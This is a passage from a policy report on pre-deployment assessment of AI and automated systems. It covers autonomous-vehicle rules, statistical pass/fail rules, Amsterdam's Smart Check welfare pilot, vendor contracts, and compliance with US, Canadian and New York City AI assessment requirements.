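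In Britain, the part of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 that covers permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the full system, including authorisation of self-driving vehicles, in the second half of 2027. Ministers will then decide whether a vehicle can drive "safely and legally", guided by a set of safety principles. A consultation on ten draft principles closed in September.

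California sets the most concrete requirements. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three stages: testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and commercial deployment. Manufacturers must prepare a structured safety case and complete 50,000 test miles in each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must also meet the state utilities commission's requirements.

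The 50,000-mile requirement provides very little evidence about crash risk. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, an average driver has a 91% chance of covering that distance without a reported crash. A vehicle that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39% chance of doing so. In practice, California's regulator has to rely on the safety case.

### The American argument over safety cases

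Two bills in the US House of Representatives would require or allow safety cases. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced in February 2026, would override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). In May, a committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, which would create federal rules for driverless commercial vehicles that cross state lines, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Either bill will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

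Marc Scribner, a transport analyst at the Reason Foundation, prefers safety cases because nobody yet agrees on the right performance standard or how to test it (Reason, 2026). Jonathan Morrison, who heads the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), told Bloomberg that the agency instead wants objective tests of driving behaviour, so that manufacturers can know for certain whether a vehicle passes (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Federal vehicle standards must be objective by law, and Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* points out that a safety case would be unlike any existing standard.

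Regulators can combine fixed tests with safety cases. They can set a pass mark for stopping behind a school bus, because everyone agrees what the vehicle should do. But they can't write a test for every street, and a manufacturer that has to pass only a published list of tests will concentrate on that list. A safety case can cover the rest, provided somebody independent reads it. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected at a hearing that the SELF DRIVE Act would not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely to the government, Smart Cities Dive reports. Without that requirement, regulators might not see a weak case until after a crash.

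### What operators disclose, and what they have missed

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, published its safety case framework in 2021. Waymo described its approach in a 2023 paper and regularly publishes crash and mileage data. Readers can use these documents to judge how the companies organise their arguments, but most of the underlying test results remain private, so readers cannot check, for example, whether a vehicle detects a child at 50 metres.

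Some operators hire outside auditors, and the UN regulation will require audits of each manufacturer's safety management system. An audit of that system checks how the company finds and fixes hazards, but doesn't repeat the braking tests. Anyone told that an operator has "passed an audit" should ask what the auditor examined, which software version the audit covered and who paid for it.

Even an experienced operator can miss an ordinary scenario. In 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Any hazard analysis for freeways should include construction zones, but the company may have tested too few layouts of cones, barriers and temporary signs, or tested them only at city speeds. An assessor can look for such gaps by asking for every scenario involving construction zones, then visiting a few real sites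 to check whether any of the scenarios resemble them.

Some failures appear only when many vehicles meet the same problem at once. During a blackout in San Francisco, traffic lights went dark and some Waymo vehicles stopped and blocked the road. It can be sensible for one car to stop at a dead signal, but dozens of stopped cars can hold up an ambulance. The safety case therefore needs claims about the whole fleet, including how many vehicles could need remote help at the same time and whether enough staff would be on duty.

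### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators have started with systems that leave a human in charge. Developers of conventional aircraft software trace each part of the code to a written requirement, but they can't do this for a neural network that learned its behaviour from data. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed "learning assurance" instead. Developers would have to show that their data cover the operational design domain, that they controlled the training process, and that the finished model works on data it has not seen. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and the agency left more autonomous ones for later. A robotaxi has no driver to catch its mistakes, as a pilot often can with the systems the paper covers.

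## Deciding whether to deploy

Before the first test result arrives, the person who will decide whether to deploy the system should write down the results it must achieve. By the time testing ends, the organisation may have spent months on the system and announced a launch date, which can make almost any result look good enough.

### From a test result to a verdict

Suppose a hospital requires a model to catch at least 80% of true cases. In the test, the model catches 170 of 200, or 85%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 89%, so the true rate could be below 80%. The model therefore fails, though it would have passed if it had caught 172.

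This rule is strict on purpose. A model that really catches only 80% of cases would pass the test about 2% of the time. But a model that really catches 85% would fail about 60% of the time. A larger test makes that failure less likely, and catching 85% of 300 cases would have been enough to pass. The hospital should fix the number of cases beforehand, because a team that keeps adding cases and rechecking is more likely to pass an inadequate model. For a harm with a maximum, such as the false positive rate, the assessor looks at the upper end of the interval instead.

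The system also has to meet each requirement separately, because averaging test results can hide a serious failure, just as averaging the ratings in an impact analysis can. Article 9 of the EU AI Act similarly requires the provider to judge whether the residual risk from each hazard is acceptable, and whether the overall residual risk is too. A system with many small risks can therefore fail this test even if each risk is tolerable by itself.

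### A framework with a fixed rule

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, propose a ready-made set of requirements for clinical decision-support systems. Their free software measures five things:

| Dimension | Main measure | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Share of patients whose yes-or-no result changes when the same facts are recorded differently | Under 5% |
| Inclusivity | Gap in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served groups | At most 0.05 |
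| Threshold stability (labelled "Sensitivity" in the framework) | Largest share of patients whose result changes as the threshold moves between 10% and 90% | At most 10% |
| Deployability | Time to score a batch of patients | At most half a second |
| Equity | Correlation between the scores and a separate measure of medical need | At least 0.70, for information only |

For the statistical measures, a model passes if the whole 95% interval is on the right side of the limit and fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side. Any other result is inconclusive, and the model needs a larger test. The result for the model that caught 170 of 200 cases would be inconclusive, so that model couldn't launch, because a system has to pass all four binding dimensions. Equity isn't binding because the result depends too much on how the testers measure need. In one dataset, the correlation was 0.15 with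 one measure and 0.76 with another.

Bellibatlu and colleagues trained models on one synthetic dataset and six public ones, and none of the seven passed all four binding dimensions. On the largest dataset, which held 99,492 hospital encounters of patients with diabetes, recording the facts differently changed only 0.04% of decisions, but the gap between groups was 0.262 and moving the threshold changed up to 49.1% of results. The best model, with an AUROC of 0.964, had inconclusive results for both the group gap and threshold stability. It also had an unfair advantage, because the data it used to predict diabetes included a blood test for diabetes. Models for credit and income data also failed on threshold stability.

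The framework can distinguish between models with similar accuracy. Three types of model trained on the invented data had AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.963, but 6.4% of one type's decisions changed depending on how the data was recorded, compared with 1.9% of another's.

The limits are harder to defend because Bellibatlu and colleagues took them from published conventions and did not calibrate them against what happened to patients. They say the 0.05 limit on the group gap, for instance, reflects "the spirit of" a US regulator's expectations. They advise users to set their own limits.

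The limit on threshold stability looks especially doubtful. The worst result on health data, 64.2%, came from a survey in which 21% of people had heart disease. A well-calibrated model would give many of those people a risk above 10%, so lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% was bound to flag far more of them. Few hospitals would make such a change. On the invented data, moving the threshold by five points changed only about 2% of results.

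A hospital could sensibly adopt the three-way verdict and the test of recording differences, then choose limits that suit its own use. The researchers regard a good result only as evidence that a model may be ready for a silent trial.

### What "acceptable" means under the AI Act

Article 9 gives no figure for acceptable residual risk, and neither will the technical standard meant to support it. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptability but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". National bodies were still collecting comments this autumn, and the German consultation closed on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). For now, each provider has to set its own threshold for acceptable risk and be able to defend it.

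Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, argues that "acceptable" means as low as reasonably practicable, a test from safety engineering. The provider must keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the Yale figures for the Epic Deterioration Index, lowering the threshold from 54 to 41 identified 4,718 more deteriorating patients and produced 83,475 more alerts, or about 18 extra alerts for each extra patient. That burden would be hard to call grossly disproportionate when a missed patient may die, unless the ward has nobody to answer the alerts.

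On this reading, the standard also rises over time. A bias that nobody knows how to remove today may be acceptable, but not once a good remedy is in common use.

The wording of Article 9 may be stricter than Teichmann's test. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". That phrase doesn't mention cost, so a court could decide that an expensive fix was still feasible.

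Harm to rights is even harder to judge. StandICT.eu notes that there are many methods for defining acceptable risks to health and safety, but that methods for other kinds of risk are lacking. Teichmann expects systematic discrimination to be unacceptable whatever the benefits, and smaller differences to need a reasoned justification. A bank that buys a credit model should ask the provider for that justification, since the two may disagree about what difference is acceptable.

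### Numerical gates or judgement?

Saparning (2026) argues in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that regulators ground an aircraft that fails on any critical point, while audits of AI systems produce only non-binding reports. He proposes scoring each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of every score's confidence interval would have to clear the regulator's threshold. A system with missing evidence wouldn't get a score.

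A numerical threshold is attractive because a manager can't argue a failing score into a pass. But someone still has to choose what to measure, and a precise formula can hide a mistake. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, then requires it to be *above* a minimum. Taken literally, this rule makes it easier for a more dangerous system to pass. He presumably intends higher scores to mean lower risk, but software that applied the formula as written would reproduce the mistake.

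Judgement has the opposite weakness. It can take account of a harm that nobody measured, and it can also bend to a launch date.

Numerical requirements and human judgement don't have to carry equal weight. An organisation can block a launch if the system fails any numerical requirement, and still let people refuse a system that meets them all. It shouldn't let anyone approve a failed system because the result was close. If a requirement turns out to be bad, the organisation can change it, record the reason and test again on new cases.

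### Options between yes and no

If a system fails a requirement, the organisation can sometimes narrow its use instead of abandoning it, for example by switching off a ward score for children. The narrower use needs enough test cases of its own, preferably ones that weren't used to choose it, because a team that searches through many wards will find one where the model looks good by luck. The excluded patients also lose any benefit the model offers.

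Another option is to have people check the model's output. The value of this depends on how many errors the checkers catch, which the organisation can measure by slipping known errors into their work. If a lender's model wrongly refuses 200 borrowers a month and underwriters reverse one in ten of those refusals, 180 are still refused.

An organisation can also approve a system on condition that someone fixes a fault by a certain date. This suits faults that do little harm in the meantime, such as an incomplete manual. A condition such as "test for bias within six months" would leave applicants exposed to any bias the test later finds. Any conditional approval should lapse automatically if nobody meets the condition. Saparning's certificates would similarly carry an expiry date, and regulators could revoke them.

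The last option is a limited pilot with a fixed size, an end date and written criteria for stopping it. Amsterdam ran one on a system that had passed its earlier tests.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check was a model for screening welfare applications. It falls outside this report's three sectors, but few organisations have documented an assessment so fully. The main account is a 2025 investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The figures below come mostly from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and the magazine's story, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

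The city began designing the system in 2019. Caseworkers were sending suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that it also wanted to spare people debt, since those who receive too much have to pay it back.

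Its developers chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Algorithm Register, the city completed assessments of data protection and human rights. Staff would check every flag before an investigation began, and a different employee would make the final decision.

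The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes people on benefits, did not. The city dropped age and several other inputs in response to the council's comments, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

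Testers then ran the first model on recent applications, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for one version of the comparison:

| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
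| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city measured fairness by the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off. But the false positive rate, in the third row, is closer to what an honest applicant would want to know, and by that measure the difference was 70%. By the measure in the last row, Dutch applicants were worse off.

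The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city tested its caseworkers too, which few organisations do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones, and they did the reverse for the rest. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew, which the city hadn't tested for. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, so the city went ahead.

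### What the pilot revealed

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications and ran between April and July 2023 according to the city's register, or between June and August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more people than before, and was about as likely as caseworkers to be right. The bias had returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

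The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Its scores therefore ran too high for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this. A silent run on incoming applications, with a limit on the number of flags, could have caught the problem before anyone faced an investigation.

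Nobody has fully explained the reversed bias. The city appears to have judged the correction on the same applications that had exposed the problem, which is a weak test of how it would work on new ones. Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applications came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −1 to +5 percentage points. That range would neither establish a bias nor rule one out. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating, so the model fails under the rule at the start of this section.

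Accounts also differ on whether the pilot properly compared the model with the old process. *MIT Technology Review* describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

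### How the city and its critics read the outcome

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, concluded that it may be too early to use AI for this purpose, and said the city would not try again.

The critics did not think more testing would solve the problem. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, said the city had used every tool that responsible-AI experts recommend on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He objected to judging people by the past behaviour of others, and warned that correcting for nationality could still leave migrant women worse off. He suggested a model to find people who are entitled to benefits but don't apply. Elisabeth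 IJmker, a city councillor, complained that the council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, when the political question of whether to profile applicants had already been settled in practice.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, drew a different lesson, which was that stopping the pilot sent applicants back to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

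Berkers is right that refusing a system also leaves a risk in place. But the model had failed on both effectiveness and fairness. The city would have had little reason to use even a perfectly fair version if it led to more investigations and was right no more often. No test could have answered the Participation Council's objection, because it was about whether to score applicants at all. A city that intends to take such an objection seriously has to hear it before spending four years on a model.

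Any assessment done in advance may also miss some discrimination. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. This is a reason to run small pilots that someone has real authority to stop, which Amsterdam at least did.

### When the provider keeps the model secret

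Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing applicants' records with the journalists, so the journalists wrote the tests and city staff ran them on the real data. The city then sent back totals for eight demographic divisions, before and after the correction. The arrangement required trust, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

A hospital or bank can use the same idea when a provider won't hand over its model. The provider can install a sealed copy on the buyer's computers, where the buyer runs it on its own records and sees only the outputs. This is better than sending records to the provider, which raises privacy problems and lets the provider study the test. The buyer can measure error rates for each group, but it can't see why the model errs or what was in the training data.

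The time to get the missing information is before signing, while the provider still wants the sale. A useful contract would include:

- a trial on the buyer's own cases, with the thresholds written into the contract and a right to walk away if the model misses them
- a description of the training data, the outcome the model learned to predict, and any cases the provider left out of its own tests
- a fixed version of the model, with enough notice of each update for the buyer to test it again
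- a ban on using the buyer's test cases for training, which would make them useless for the next test
- permission to show the results to auditors, regulators and other buyers
- access to logs, prompt warning of faults found elsewhere, and the right to suspend the model without a penalty

The right to withdraw from the purchase matters most, because a buyer that has already paid will find it hard to act on a failed test. A promise of compensation is weaker because it may repay the hospital for a bad model, but only after the model has missed a patient's illness.

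A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get these terms alone, but it could buy jointly with others. If the provider still refuses to allow a trial or describe its data, the buyer should record those requirements as failed. Otherwise a provider could do better by hiding a bad result than by reporting it.

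## Checking whether assessments are carried out

Many hospitals tell surveyors that they test their AI models, but nobody verifies the answers. Public records allow a better check if a rule specifies which systems need an assessment and organisations have to publish something about each one. An outsider could then divide the number of assessed systems by the number that needed assessing, although both numbers are hard to find in practice.

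### The US federal inventory

Memorandum M-25-21 requires US federal agencies to assess high-impact AI before deployment and to publish a yearly list of their AI uses, though the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish a list. The 2025 lists contain 3,611 uses, of which agencies class 445 as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has 215 of the 445.

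Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. This is not the share that agencies failed to test, because a thoroughly tested system would still be counted if the agency left the question about appeals blank.

An independent tracker, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, breaks the answers down by safeguard. Its figures for the 445 high-impact uses include these:

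| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

The tracker's introduction says that about seven in ten *agencies* have said nothing about each safeguard, but that figure is for systems. A bigger problem is that many of the 445 systems didn't need an answer. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires these answers only for fully deployed, high-impact uses. VA had 90 such uses in April 2026, so more than half of its 215 systems needed no answers.

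The figures also seem to be out of date. In April, VA filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 deployed uses, and it says it now complies. But the tracker, last rebuilt in August from OMB's combined file, shows only 45 completed tests across the government. OMB's file probably doesn't include VA's new answers, and the Brookings figure, published in mid-April, may not either.

Agencies gave no answer for 318 of the 445 systems, so the file doesn't show what share of them completed testing. The share is 10% if agencies tested none of the 318 and 82% if they tested all of them.

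### What a blank field can show

An agency may leave a field blank because it didn't run a test, because it didn't have to answer, or because it withheld the answer. OMB lets agencies withhold details that the law protects from disclosure, but they may not withhold details to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. MeriTalk reports that the Justice Department said it had withheld some information for legal reasons. A blank for a deployed high-impact system is still a good reason to ask the agency for its test report.

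A completed field is also weak evidence because the question about testing is multiple choice. An agency can answer it without publishing how many cases it tested, how many errors it found or which groups it compared.

The most revealing answer an agency can give is that an assessment is "in progress" for a system already in use, because it shows that the agency began using the system on people before it had finished assessing it. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces and fingerprints, in May 2025. Eight months later, it was still working on the impact assessment and had no appeal process, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. ICE also began screening job applicants' résumés with a language model in January 2026, while pre-deployment testing was still under way. Neither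 case was necessarily a breach at the time, since agencies had until April to document their safeguards.

The public lists omit some systems. The Internal Revenue Service had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive to report publicly or exempt as research, according to *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office.

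### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the system. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports a mixture of compliance, relabelling and silence:

| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the fields for 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
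| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, though its own inventory showed no completed independent review |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed Microsoft Copilot uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system; its one deployed high-impact use still fell short |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no update |

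Homeland Security updated its inventory in July and filled in most of the missing fields. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes how it also removed information. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its answers about safeguards. ICE also deleted these answers for a number-plate reader. It moved the reader, which had been operational since September 2025, back to "pilot", a status that can exempt a system from the safeguards.

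In January, the Justice Department's FBI had completed none of the requirements for its nine deployed high-impact AI uses. By the time FedScoop reported on the subject again, some of the other late agencies had posted updates, but the Justice Department still had not.

Agencies have hardly used waivers. FedScoop describes one, listed in the Energy Department's inventory, that excuses a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department doesn't class the tool as high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver.

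Relabelling a use as not high-impact is probably more attractive to an agency than a waiver. A waiver requires a written risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a new certification every year, and may lift only one requirement. If the agency decides that the use isn't high-impact, none of the requirements apply.

Waivers could become more common at Homeland Security. Since September, its chief AI officer has been able to waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that these waivers need no independent review and never expire. The waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so the conditions in M-25-21 should still apply to high-impact uses.

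### Canada's assessments and its AI register

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has been compulsory since 2019. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that federal departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. In November 2025 the government released a register of 409 AI systems at 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses the whole register.

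Dividing 22 by 409 (about 5%) doesn't give the compliance rate, because the two counts are 15 months apart. The register also includes early projects and many kinds of AI, while the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires the assessment only for automated decision systems.

Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems are for internal use, which leaves about 57 that aren't. Those 57 aren't the right denominator either, because internal systems can also affect the public. For example, only staff use the Employment Insurance model that sorts old claims, but it can affect how much money a claimant receives, and the department completed an assessment for it.

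Das and colleagues describe the register's fields as covering each system's users, developer, data and status, among other things. None of the fields records whether the system needs an impact assessment. An extra column, with a link to the assessment or a reason for not having one, would let anyone calculate the compliance rate.

The register could still miss the worst cases, the systems that nobody assessed. The OECD notes that the government assembled it partly from existing impact assessments. Assessed systems are therefore more likely to be in it.

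### New York City's hiring law

Researchers and auditors have examined New York City's Local Law 144 unusually closely, though it covers hiring, which is outside the three sectors. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and ethnicity, but the law sets no pass mark.

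In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may be ignoring the law.

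The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement provides stronger evidence. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied heavily on complaints but received only two in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department.

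Rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain. A regulator could instead ask a random sample of employers which tools they use and why they think the law doesn't cover them.

### Surveys of security testing

Security tests leave fewer public records, so the figures come from surveys. In the 2025 edition of the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook*, produced with the consultancy Accenture, 37% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment. In the 2026 edition, 64% did, with 40% reviewing their tools periodically and 24% assessing them only once.

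The rise is large enough to suggest a real change, but business and security leaders were reporting on their own organisations, and the mix of respondents can change from year to year. "A process" could mean anything from a form for the supplier to months of testing with adapted attacks. A hospital that asks its supplier whether patient data are encrypted could answer yes to the survey without testing for poisoning or hidden instructions.

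*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, mostly from Microsoft, reports on interviews with people at 28 organisations. Interviewees at 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The sample is small, and better tools have appeared since, so the study can't establish how common testing is today.

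### Why assessments are missing

The best-supported explanation is that organisations decide for themselves whether a rule covers them. The Department of Health and Human Services classes two of its 447 AI uses (0.4%) as high-impact, compared with 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* One use that HHS no longer classes as high-impact extracts data about parents separated from their children at the border.

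Agencies across the government decided that 110 AI uses on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes weren't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They often argued that the AI wasn't a "principal basis" for a decision. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management encouraged this reading for hiring. It reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026).

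That is reasonable if the review really is independent. But an official with 300 applications and a ranked list may read only the top 20, in which case the AI has in effect rejected the other 280. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision. Her test would be harder to evade, but it would also cover many minor tools and add work for agencies that are already behind.

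Most labels have stayed the same, and not every downgrade is an attempt to evade the rules. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies kept 175 in the stricter category for riskier uses, moved 32 out of it and moved eight into it.

An outside check can challenge an agency's own judgment about which AI uses are high-impact. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses and left out of its AI inventory a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers told the agency's inspector general that the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), and the agency agreed to improve how it identifies such uses.

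Weak enforcement also contributes. M-25-21 relies on agencies to shut down their own non-compliant systems. Homeland Security was months late, and there is no public sign that OMB penalised it. The New York audit is better evidence of weak enforcement, because the auditors examined the same companies as the regulator and found far more problems.

Some evidence suggests that agencies lack staff. Brookings counted only 160 federal job advertisements for full-time roles requiring AI expertise from the start of 2025, compared with 318 technical advertisements mentioning AI in 2024 alone. An Agriculture Department official said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). But the VA completed the fields for 90 systems, while NASA hadn't finished the independent review of its only system. Agencies also had plenty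 of warning, because they had been working towards similar requirements since March 2024.

Lack of access to suppliers' models is the weakest explanation. Contractors helped to build 72% of the deployed uses whose origin Brookings could determine, so the problem is common. But M-25-21 lets agencies test a closed model from the outside. Of the safeguards, agencies had least often set up an appeal process, which doesn't require seeing a model's code.

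### Whether assessments change systems

A few signs suggest that assessments, or at least their deadlines, make agencies act. VA withdrew four AI uses around the April deadline, and Labor says it stopped uses that fell short. Neither agency has published which test or finding led to each decision.

Homeland Security's July update listed two retired ICE tools, the résumé screener and Hurricane Score. Since 2019, Hurricane Score had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The department didn't say why it retired the tools. An assessment may have exposed a problem, but Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guesses that Hurricane Score didn't help ICE as intended.

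The best-documented case remains Amsterdam's welfare model, which the city cancelled after the pilot went badly.

In Canada, published assessments have most clearly affected people outside government. Kaye reports that immigration lawyers use them to learn how automated systems sort their clients' applications. In one case, the department also published its analysis of how a work-permit tool affected people by gender and age. From this, lawyers learned that an applicant's travel history and country of origin affected how the tool categorised them. This helps them question decisions, but it isn't evidence that the department changed the tool.

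Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials who oversaw the Canadian process, told Kaye that assessments had improved over the first five years but remained uneven in quality. He and a colleague said assessments were better when lawyers and subject experts worked on them alongside IT staff. That is plausible, but the officials were judging their own programme.

Das and colleagues are more sceptical about what disclosure achieves. They argue that Canada's register describes what each tool does but contains little about the staff who use it, their training or the uncertainty they have to manage. A reader can learn that a system exists, but not enough to challenge one of its decisions. They warn that such registers could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". The careless answers in the Employment Insurance assessment suggest that the assessments themselves carry the same risk.

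Public records probably also miss some successes. If a team abandons an idea because of an early assessment, the system may never appear in a register, and a team that quietly removes a biased input may publish only the improved version. If Canadian departments published both their design-stage and pre-launch questionnaires, readers could see what changed in between. In the United States, OMB makes agencies list a retired system for one more year but doesn't ask them why they retired it.
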